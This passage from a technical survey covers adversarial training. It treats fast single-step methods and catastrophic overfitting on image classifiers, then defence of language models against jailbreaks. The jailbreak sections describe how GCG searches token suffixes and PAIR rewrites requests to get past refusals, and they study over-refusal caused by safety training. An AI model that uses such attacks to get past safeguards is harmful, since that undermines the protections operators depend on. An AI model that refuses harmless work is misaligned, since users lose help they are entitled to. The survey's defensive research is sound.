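Random-start FGSM also produced a less robust model than PGD-7 did with the same network and recipe. PGD-7 reached 50.69% robust accuracy, 4.6 points more. Wong and colleagues describe random-start FGSM as just as effective as PGD training. This is true if the comparison is with the original PGD-7 model, which reached 45.80%.

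It is fairer to compare speed by measuring how long each method takes to reach the same robustness. FGSM, the single-step attack, reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes. PGD-7 needed only 10 epochs but took 17.5 minutes. Free training took almost exactly as long as PGD-7 because it needed 80 epochs. FGSM was therefore 2.8 times as fast as PGD-7 for this modest target, and free training had no speed advantage over PGD-7 once PGD-7 used the better training recipe.

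The time saved on ImageNet also came from several sources. At ε = 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.43% robust accuracy in 12.1 hours, and free training reached 43.28% in 52.2 hours. Part of this gap came from 16-bit arithmetic, which only the FGSM run used. With 16-bit arithmetic, free training took 38.8 hours. FGSM training also used small images in its early epochs, so an epoch took 20 minutes at first and 96 minutes at the end.

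Wong and colleagues tested whether FGSM training makes models robust or only makes their weaknesses harder for PGD to find. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and networks small enough for exact verification. At ε = 0.1, an exact solver proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one, so the robustness was genuine in this setting. Nobody can run the same proof on a CIFAR-10 network.

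### Attacking fewer images, or attacking later

Another approach is to run the full attack less often. With ten PGD steps, attacking only half of each batch cuts the average computation per image from the equivalent of 23 forward passes to 13, a saving of 43%. Training on clean images for the first half of the epochs saves the same amount. Data-selection methods try to choose the images that are most useful to attack, which is worthwhile only if choosing them takes much less computation than attacking them. All these methods rely on robustness transferring from attacked images to the others, and it can transfer to some extent even to classes that were never attacked.

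The attack can also stop on each image as soon as the model mislabels it. This saves the most computation early in training, when the model is easy to fool. However, the model then trains on images just past its decision boundary instead of the worst ones within the perturbation limit, which weakens the training objective.

There is some reason to use a single-step attack early in training and a multi-step attack later. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a single step solves the inner maximisation well at the beginning of training but can fail badly later. They also describe a method that starts with FGSM and switches to PGD. The reasoning is that accuracy in the inner attack matters most near the end. If the switch comes halfway and PGD takes ten steps, the average is 14 forward passes per image, compared with 23 for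 PGD throughout. The saving disappears if the switch has to come early. Pan and Yao's benchmark covers no method that attacks only part of the data, so it does not compare these savings with those of the single-step methods.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two 0.00% rows in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. In a typical run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM training from zero went well until about epoch 23. Then robust accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so evaluating with FGSM alone would have hidden the failure.

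Catastrophic overfitting can be detected during training by running a multi-step attack on images set aside for the purpose. Wong and colleagues used a small batch of training data. Running PGD-10 once per epoch on 1,000 images adds less than a tenth to the computation of an FGSM epoch on CIFAR-10. But the attack must be strong enough to reveal the failure. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested a collapsing model with three PGD steps of 2/255 each. The model's accuracy under that attack rose to 86% while its accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

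Detecting the collapse and restoring the last good weights only partly solves the problem. For FGSM with zero initialization, Wong and colleagues recovered a model with 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 71.14%, about 14 points below that of the collapsed model. Stopping early also skips the last epochs, when the learning rate falls and the model would normally improve.

### The loss stops being locally linear

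FGSM uses one gradient to predict the effect of a whole step:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)$$

If this straight-line approximation were exact everywhere within the limit, FGSM would find the true maximum, because moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient would be the best possible change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η within the limit:

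$$\text{gradient alignment} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the run described above, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch as the collapse. Before that, the loss PGD could reach was never more than 5% higher than FGSM's, so the single step was almost as strong an attack as PGD.

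They then found the same collapse in a network with one layer and only four filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the image). One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies faint noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters that caused the collapse in deep networks, so it may happen differently in a ResNet.

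The linearity account also explains the benefit of a random start better than the original explanation did. A random start shortens the perturbation, which keeps it where the straight-line approximation is better. With α = 10/255 and clipping, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a 7/255 step and no randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% from a random start, while the full 8/255 step gave 36.35%. Wong and colleagues thought that randomness helped because the model saw changes of every size and not just ±ε. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD-10 and pushed every finished perturbation out to ±ε at every pixel, robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD-10, so variety in size was unnecessary.

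A random start only raises the perturbation limit at which FGSM training collapses. Training with random-start FGSM worked up to ε = 9/255 and collapsed at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger limits. At ε = 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, while PGD-10 reached 30.65%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty to the training loss, called GradAlign:

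$$\lambda\,\big(1 - \text{gradient alignment}\big)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their experiments, FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse at 16/255 over five random seeds, and it narrowed the gap to PGD-10. It also avoided collapse at 24/255 and 32/255. But reducing a penalty on gradients requires differentiating those gradients, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. In Pan and Yao's experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign training took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,573 for PGD training, and gave lower robust accuracy.

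Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, got a very different result at 16/255. GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs, and the final models had 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD. Both results may be correct, because the studies differ in network details and training recipe, and the learning-rate schedule and number of epochs can determine whether a run collapses. Even so, GradAlign looks less dependable than it did in 2020.

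The ImageNet results don't fully fit the pattern either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what they had found on CIFAR-10. They used too few random seeds to know whether this was chance.

### Newer explanations

Lost linearity explains what goes wrong with the attack, but not why training makes the network lose it. Several recent papers propose explanations or earlier warning signs.

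*Abnormal adversarial examples.* An attack is supposed to raise the loss, but in single-step training some images have a lower loss after the attack than before it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse. Its proposed remedy, AAER, adds a penalty that discourages them and requires very little extra computation. However, in tests reported in *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), the share of abnormal examples rose after gradient alignment fell. This suggests they are more likely an effect of the distorted loss than its first cause.

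*Overfitting to one step length.* Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed model with FGSM steps of many lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, whereas a shorter step should do less damage to a robust model. The model had learned to classify inputs correctly at the distance the training attack moves them, but had become wrong at shorter distances, which they call epsilon overfitting.

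Their warning signal, PertAlign, compares the pixel gradient used to make the attack with the pixel gradient at the finished adversarial example. Training already computes the first, and extending the weight update's backward pass by one layer gives the second, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

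SORA, the training method built on this, shortens the attack step when the gradient changes quickly. It is a second-order method in the sense that it uses the curvature of the loss, though it never computes the full matrix of second derivatives. A running average v measures how well the first gradient predicts the second, and the longest allowed step is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\frac{16}{255},\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

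for ε = 8/255. With v = 0.5, the limit is 0.04, or about 10/255. Once v passes about 0.68, the loss counts as nearly linear and the method allows the full 16/255. SORA then draws a random step between zero and α\* for each colour value.

On CIFAR-10, α\* stayed at its maximum for almost the whole run, so the adaptive step had little effect. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, where SORA kept 35.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.89% for AAER and 1.90% for N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise. Removing the adaptive step reduced SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random sampling of step lengths lowered it only to 45.35%. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that step length matters more than variety, and it counts against the emphasis on variety in the epsilon-overfitting account.

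*Weight drift.* Pan saved the weights every 100 batches during an FGSM run, along with their exponential moving average, which changes slowly because each new set of weights contributes only a little. Between two saved points, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% the whole time.

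He then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its value, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. He attributes this to the network drifting in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not correct it.

If that is right, returning to the average should undo the damage. Pan tested this by resetting the weights to their average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images dropped more than 8 points below its best value. The timing was critical. On one random seed, a threshold of 8 points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. The rule does not save plain FGSM training, because there the average eventually drifts too. It needs a base method with extra loss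 terms that keep the model's outputs on clean and attacked images close together.

Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations can act as weak backdoor triggers. A backdoor trigger is a hidden pattern that someone adds to a model's training data so that the model learns to react to it. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and the network may learn to classify from the perturbation instead of the picture. This would explain why a collapsed model can classify attacked images better than clean ones.

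They tried to remove such patterns by pushing each perturbation away from its class average, and the collapse stopped. They also found that a few weights in collapsed models lie far from their layer's average, much like the overgrown filter in the four-filter network. Penalizing these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs at 16/255, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.70% for random-start FGSM. Neither result proves the shortcut theory, since very different penalties also prevent collapse. Their own measurements also fit the theory poorly, because the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, with only a faint class pattern left.

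*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost entirely lost the features that several classes share. This finding is compatible with any of the other accounts of the collapse.

The two explanations differ most clearly on the training loss. If the network has found a shortcut, its loss on attacked images should fall, because it can easily read the label off the perturbation. If it has merely drifted, the loss should stay about the same. Pan's measurements favour drift, but less strongly than they seem to, because he used label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability on the wrong classes. With his setting, the loss cannot fall below about 1.4, so a real improvement can look small as a percentage. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's jump from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM looks much more like the result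 of a shortcut than of drift.

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images for one epoch could bring a model out of the collapse, at least for a while. This conflicts with Pan's claim that the attack does nothing after the collapse, so the model in effect trains on clean data. If that were so, continued FGSM training should have had the same effect as the clean epoch. The perturbations must therefore still affect what the collapsed model learns, which favours the shortcut account, although the two experiments used different values of ε.

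### How close single-step training comes to PGD

Pan and Yao trained the same small network with each method for 100 epochs, using no extra data. They kept the best checkpoint from each run, which is why FGSM from zero scores above 0% here. The table shows average AutoAttack accuracy over three runs at ε = 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
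| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 1,824 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 |
| Free training | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 1,979 |
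| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 |
| FGSM from zero | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD. Several of them easily beat PGD without weight averaging, but the fast methods all use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with PGD that also uses it (first row). LIET is half a point behind that version of PGD on CIFAR-10, a quarter of a point behind on CIFAR-100 and level on Tiny-ImageNet, and it takes about 40% of the time or less. Weight averaging adds 6 points to PGD on CIFAR-10 and takes about 1% more time. That gain is far larger than the difference between PGD and the leading fast methods when all of them use weight averaging.

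Choosing a method by its CIFAR-10 score is risky. NuAT, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, is the best fast method in the table on CIFAR-10 but the worst on the other two datasets. Random-start FGSM's results vary widely between runs even on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. If a method takes 40% of PGD's time but needs three attempts, it takes longer in total than one PGD run.

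Pan reports 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for his reset method after 1.05 hours of training, against about 2 hours for PGD. The method also beats PGD with weight averaging by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. The reset itself contributed little to those gains, since it triggered in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on the other datasets. Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence of safety because, as Pan notes, they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Pan also co-authored the benchmark and LIET, so much of the evidence that the gap has closed comes from one group.

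*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) offers some support with a separate method, which adapts the norm that shapes the FGSM step. The basic version takes only 2% more time than plain FGSM training. A version with a noisy start and a consistency term reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. It is slightly disappointing that this result needed noise, since the paper presents the method as a way to avoid it.

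All these comparisons use equal numbers of epochs, not equal training time. PGD could have run for about 37 epochs in the 2,605 seconds that LIET took, but Pan and Yao did not test a PGD run of that length, which might have done well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 50.48% from PGD-10 in 30 epochs with a faster schedule, though they evaluated it with PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The single-step methods nearly match PGD at equal epochs, but their advantage at equal time could be much smaller than it appears from the table.

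## Adversarial training of language models

The attacks on images that need little computation all change pixels by small amounts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, so the inner attack takes far more computation on text. The main alternative is to attack the numbers that the model computes from the text, which can be changed by small amounts, in the hope that the resulting robustness transfers to real text. It often does, but the model can become much less useful.

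For a chat model, the adversarial example is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Other experiments use language models as classifiers, for example to detect spam, and the attacker tries to change the label the model assigns. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, so lower is better.

### Why the search is slow on text

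A language model starts by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a table with one entry per token. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding, just as with an image's pixels. But a step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that matches no entry in the table, so no text can produce it.

An attacker who needs real text has to choose tokens from the model's vocabulary. In the most common threat model, the attacker may add a suffix of fixed length to the prompt. If the suffix has ten tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible suffixes. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard attack of this kind, uses the gradient only to shortlist promising one-token changes. It then runs the model on many of these candidates, keeps the best one and repeats.

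R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) was the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust against a range of attacks. It uses GCG as its inner attack and needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann et al., 2024). A ten-step PGD attack needs ten of each, or 128.5 times fewer passes in total.

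### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues moved the inner attack to the embeddings, where PGD works as it does on images. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), repeats these steps:

1. Take a harmful prompt x, a harmful answer ŷ, and a safe answer y, which is the same short refusal for every prompt.
2. Run ten gradient steps on the prompt's embeddings to find a perturbation δ that makes ŷ as likely as possible. Each token's embedding may move by at most ε, which is 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length.
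3. On the perturbed prompt, train the model to make y more likely and ŷ less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, without an attack, to keep the model useful.

With p for the model's probabilities and the subscript u for ordinary conversations, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x_u,y_u)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

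The attack aims for one particular bad answer, whereas PGD on images usually tries to cause any error. The second term has no lower limit because the probability of ŷ can always shrink further, so the method nearly switches off each of the first two terms once that term passes a cut-off.

A variant called CAPO does not use the ordinary conversations. It measures how far training has shifted the model's preference from ŷ towards y, compared with the original model on the unperturbed prompt, and penalises any difference between this shift and a fixed target. Once the model reaches the target, the penalty no longer pushes it further towards refusing. A higher target makes the model more robust but less useful.

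Xhonneux and colleagues report that their approach needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. This figure compares whole training runs, which took about 166 million passes for R2D2 and 553,000 for CAPO. Only part of the difference comes from CAPO's attack needing less computation, because R2D2 also trained on 22 times as many examples, counting repeats. R2D2 reuses old suffixes between updates, so it averaged about 324 passes per training example rather than 2,570. CAPO averaged 24, which is 13.5 times fewer than R2D2.

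CAPO with a single attack step of size ε gave about the same robustness as with ten steps, and slightly worse usefulness.

### Hidden layers, mixed attacks and a smaller attack model

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation deeper in the network. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) perturbs the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps to perturb the embeddings and three hidden layers at once. The training loss has the same two parts as the safety half of CAT, one that favors the harmless answer and one that penalizes the harmful answer.

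*MixAT* (2025) argues that training on continuous perturbations alone doesn't cover everything an attacker can do with words, so it adds some discrete attacks, including paraphrased prompts. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) measured an average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B of 3.1% after MixAT and 6.3% after CAT, and described the two methods' running times as comparable. Their tests used only 40 prompts, so the difference comes from a handful of successful attacks.

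Even continuous attacks take up much of the training time. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. The paper's method reduces this by searching for the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model, the surrogate, and then applying it to the full model, which uses attack transfer for defense.

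The surrogate lacks a quarter of the neurons in the model's MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. He and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest product of activation and gradient, summed over a small set of training examples. On Pythia-1.4B, using this surrogate cut the computation per step by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. The success rate rose to 89% when they removed half the neurons by the same rule, and to 95% when they removed a random quarter.

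They also froze the model's weights and trained only a small correction to its hidden states. The table compares the combined method with three others on classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. Each cell gives the compute per training step, in trillions of floating-point operations, followed by GCG's success rate.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
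| R2D2 | 3,750 / 58% | 331 / 35% | 162 / 19% |
| CAT | 185 / 8% | 76 / 35% | 32 / 19% |
| LAT | 167 / 2% | 66 / 10% | 29 / 14% |
| Surrogate and small correction | 140 / 15% | 39 / 26% | 20 / 33% |

The combined method uses 29.6% fewer operations per step than LAT on average, but only 16% fewer on the largest model, where a saving would be worth most. It is clearly less robust than LAT in all three cases. On Pythia-1.4B, more of that loss came from training only a small part of the model (14% to 26%) than from the surrogate (26% to 33%). The better reason to use the method may be that it reduces peak GPU memory by 57% to 74%.

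The table also gives a second estimate of how much computation continuous attacks save. R2D2 took 4 to 22 times as much computation per step as the two continuous methods, so the saving is large but far less than 299-fold.

### Carry-over from embeddings to text

A model that resists perturbed embeddings might still fail on real jailbreaks. The perturbations are small and produce embeddings that don't correspond to any text, while a jailbreak may add or rewrite many tokens.

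Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. Robustness to text attacks improved on average for every model. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr-7B model trained with R2D2 and 10% against one trained with CAT. PAIR still succeeded often against the CAT versions of Phi-3 and Mistral-7B. The CAPO version of Phi-3 withstood every attack in the main evaluation, though zero successes on 40 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

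The perturbations seem to cause the improvement. When the researchers ran CAPO on the Gemma model without any attack, the model became no more robust.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the first could be a proxy for the second. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because their p-value of 0.0075 at that correlation implies only four data points, all of them versions of one small Gemma model.

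*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) provides better support. Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT and attacked each with six methods, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts per request. Attack success fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. The table shows results for two of the attacks and a measure of usefulness.

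| Model | GCG success, before and after CAT | PAIR success, before and after | Win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
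| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

The robustness carries over, though unevenly, and the training loss matters as well as the perturbation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B was 10.0% after CAT but 44.1% after CAPO, even though both methods perturb the embeddings in the same way. As with images, a better attack could succeed more often.

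### Lost usefulness and excess refusals

The win rate in the table is how often a language model acting as judge preferred the model's answers to an older OpenAI model's on ordinary requests, corrected for length. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16%. A model can resist jailbreaks by giving poor answers to everything, and that may be much of what happened here. The win rate doesn't distinguish refusals from bad answers.

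Such damage hardly shows up on the usual benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that CAT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 59% to 56%. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers normally use the chat template, the markup that surrounds a user's message in a real conversation, when they test safety but not when they run these exams. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still do well on the exam.

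They wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful training data, and found that the R2D2 model often refused them. Their own models refused far less often, but all the models had partly learned to react to phrasing. The models tended to refuse requests in the style of the training data and accept the same requests in another style, whether harmful or harmless. This hurts safety as well as usefulness, because an attacker can rephrase a harmful request.

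Harsher training can make the model refuse harmless requests again. Zhang and colleagues propose giving more weight to the adversarial examples on which the model does worst. On Llama-3-8B, one version of this method cut the average attack success rate from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless requests. Another version cut the rate to 4.5% and left the model about as useful as the CAT model.

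### A theory of the carry-over

Fu and Wang also offer a mathematical explanation for why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input. They study a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with linear attention that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N example points with their answers, followed by a query point. An embedding matrix W converts each point into an embedding. During training, an attacker moves the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last M example points by up to ρ.

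Their theorem bounds the error R under the test-time attack:

$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. Training with a larger ε shrinks the fraction and so lowers the bound on the error under input attacks.

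The result assumes that the weights start from a special symmetric arrangement, and that training follows a continuous version of gradient descent on a simpler upper bound of the true adversarial loss. It also assumes that the embedding has no more dimensions than the input. This last condition is milder than it sounds, since real models also compress a long list of tokens into shorter vectors.

A more serious problem is that the theorem does not model discrete tokens, which are the main difficulty with text. Its test-time attacker moves input points by small continuous amounts, so the theorem connects one kind of continuous perturbation to another.

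The bound is also only an upper limit, so the real error could stay the same or rise while the bound falls. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, which may change with ε. If W stays fixed and ε grows very large, the formula for the trained model shrinks every prediction towards zero. The fraction in the bound then vanishes, and the constant term covers the error of a model that ignores its prompt. Such a model is robust but unhelpful, like a chat model that refuses everything.

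Fu and Wang tested a practical suggestion from the theory, that a robust model's embedding matrix should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small. They added a penalty on the spread of these values to CAT. Vicuna-7B's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The new method also weighted the safety loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for plain CAT, and this change alone could explain the gains in usefulness. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on Vicuna-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, so the experiments give the theory little support.

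### How the cost changes with model size

Language-model experiments normally start from a model that has already been through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Adversarial training then adds a short extra stage, whereas the record-setting image models were trained on attacked inputs throughout. The extra compute can therefore be small compared with pretraining, if it doesn't grow too quickly with model size.

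*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* gives the most detailed measurements. Its experiments used Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (up to 7 billion) as classifiers for narrow tasks, such as detecting spam or checking whether two strings match. Each round of adversarial training ran GCG on 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation in total, because each round required more computation.

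At every model size, robustness to GCG carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. When the attacker's tokens were inserted 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small models kept less. No model size was reliably robust when the tokens came at the start. That last test used a single random seed, but it suggests that these models learned to withstand suffixes rather than added text in general.

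At each model size, when the computation used for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep a 2% success rate. This balance shifted towards the defender as models got larger. If the shift continued, attacks would eventually require more computation than defence, but none of the models had reached that point.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the published Pythia data and registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The reanalysis measures the total computation for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until GCG's success rate falls to 10% and stays there at the next checkpoint. On the spam task, with eight models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, this computation grew as

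$$\text{defence compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

where N is the number of parameters and the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation to reach the target. Pretraining computation grew in proportion to N, because all the Pythia models saw the same 300 billion tokens. So the defence's share of it fell, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This is consistent with the finding that larger models cost more to defend, since the absolute cost still rose.

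The estimates for three other tasks were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49. But the exponent may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, while the largest trained for five rounds against attacks that strengthened quickly. The slower schedule probably made small models appear to need more compute than they did. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the original exponent is too low.

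No model of any size reached the 10% target when the training attack used random tokens instead of GCG. The defence's compute as a percentage of pretraining compute depends on the length of pretraining. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as Pythia, so the same defence would be a far smaller percentage for a Qwen2.5 model of equal size.

These figures are for classifiers on narrow tasks, where the attacker wants one wrong label and the defender can check every answer automatically. A chat model has to refuse harmful requests on any subject without refusing harmless ones, and the spam result is not an estimate of the cost of training it to do so.

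### Further fine-tuning and other languages

Developers often fine-tune a language model for a new purpose, and this can weaken ordinary safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on 340 harmful examples removed GPT-4's safeguards, and other work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2 models on specific tasks often made them more sensitive to adversarial attacks and much easier to jailbreak.

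Neither result comes from adversarially trained models, so it is uncertain whether the robustness of such models would last any longer. There is some reason to doubt it, because Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAT and CAPO for fewer than 800 updates and changed the model only through a small set of added weights. Later fine-tuning could plausibly undo much of that change. The experiments with CAT, LAT and R2D2 described above do not test this, because they measured robustness straight after adversarial training.

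The CAT experiments tested only English requests, and the models' refusals depended partly on the phrasing of the training data. Translating a request changes its tokens much more than rephrasing it does, so robustness in English is weak evidence of robustness in another language.

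## Theorems on when robustness carries over

The compute used for adversarial training would be easier to justify if one robust model could serve many later tasks. Several theorems give conditions under which robustness carries over to new data, in some cases with no further adversarial training. None covers full fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train all of the model's weights.

### A frozen representation with a new final layer

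In an image classifier, the early layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the final layer, usually linear, turns that list into one score per class. In linear probing, the developer freezes the representation of a robust model and trains only a new final layer for the new task. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how much robustness linear probing can lose.

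Let g(x) be the representation of an image x and W_y the final layer's weights for class y, so that the score of class y is f(x)_y = W_y · g(x). If y has the highest score, no allowed change δ can alter the prediction as long as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\ne y}\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

The left side is the furthest an attack can move the representation. The right side is the smallest value, across all other classes, of class y's lead over that class divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weights.

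The proof bounds how much an attack can change the lead of class y over class j, which equals (W_y − W_j) · g(x). If an attack moves the representation by a vector v, the lead changes by (W_y − W_j) · v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of W_y − W_j times the length of v. Suppose the weight difference has length 2 and the representation moves by at most 0.5. The lead then changes by at most 1.0, so a lead of 1.2 is safe. If the representation can move by 0.8, the lead could change by 1.6, and the guarantee no longer holds. The image may still be robust, because the lead changes by the full 1.6 only if the representation moves exactly along the direction of the weight difference.

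A second theorem covers a whole dataset. Nern and colleagues take the furthest movement for each image, average it over the dataset, and call the result the adversarial sensitivity score. For the usual cross-entropy loss, on any fixed set of images,

$$\text{adversarial loss} - \text{clean loss} \;\le\; 2\,\max_i \|W_i\|_2 \times \text{sensitivity score}$$

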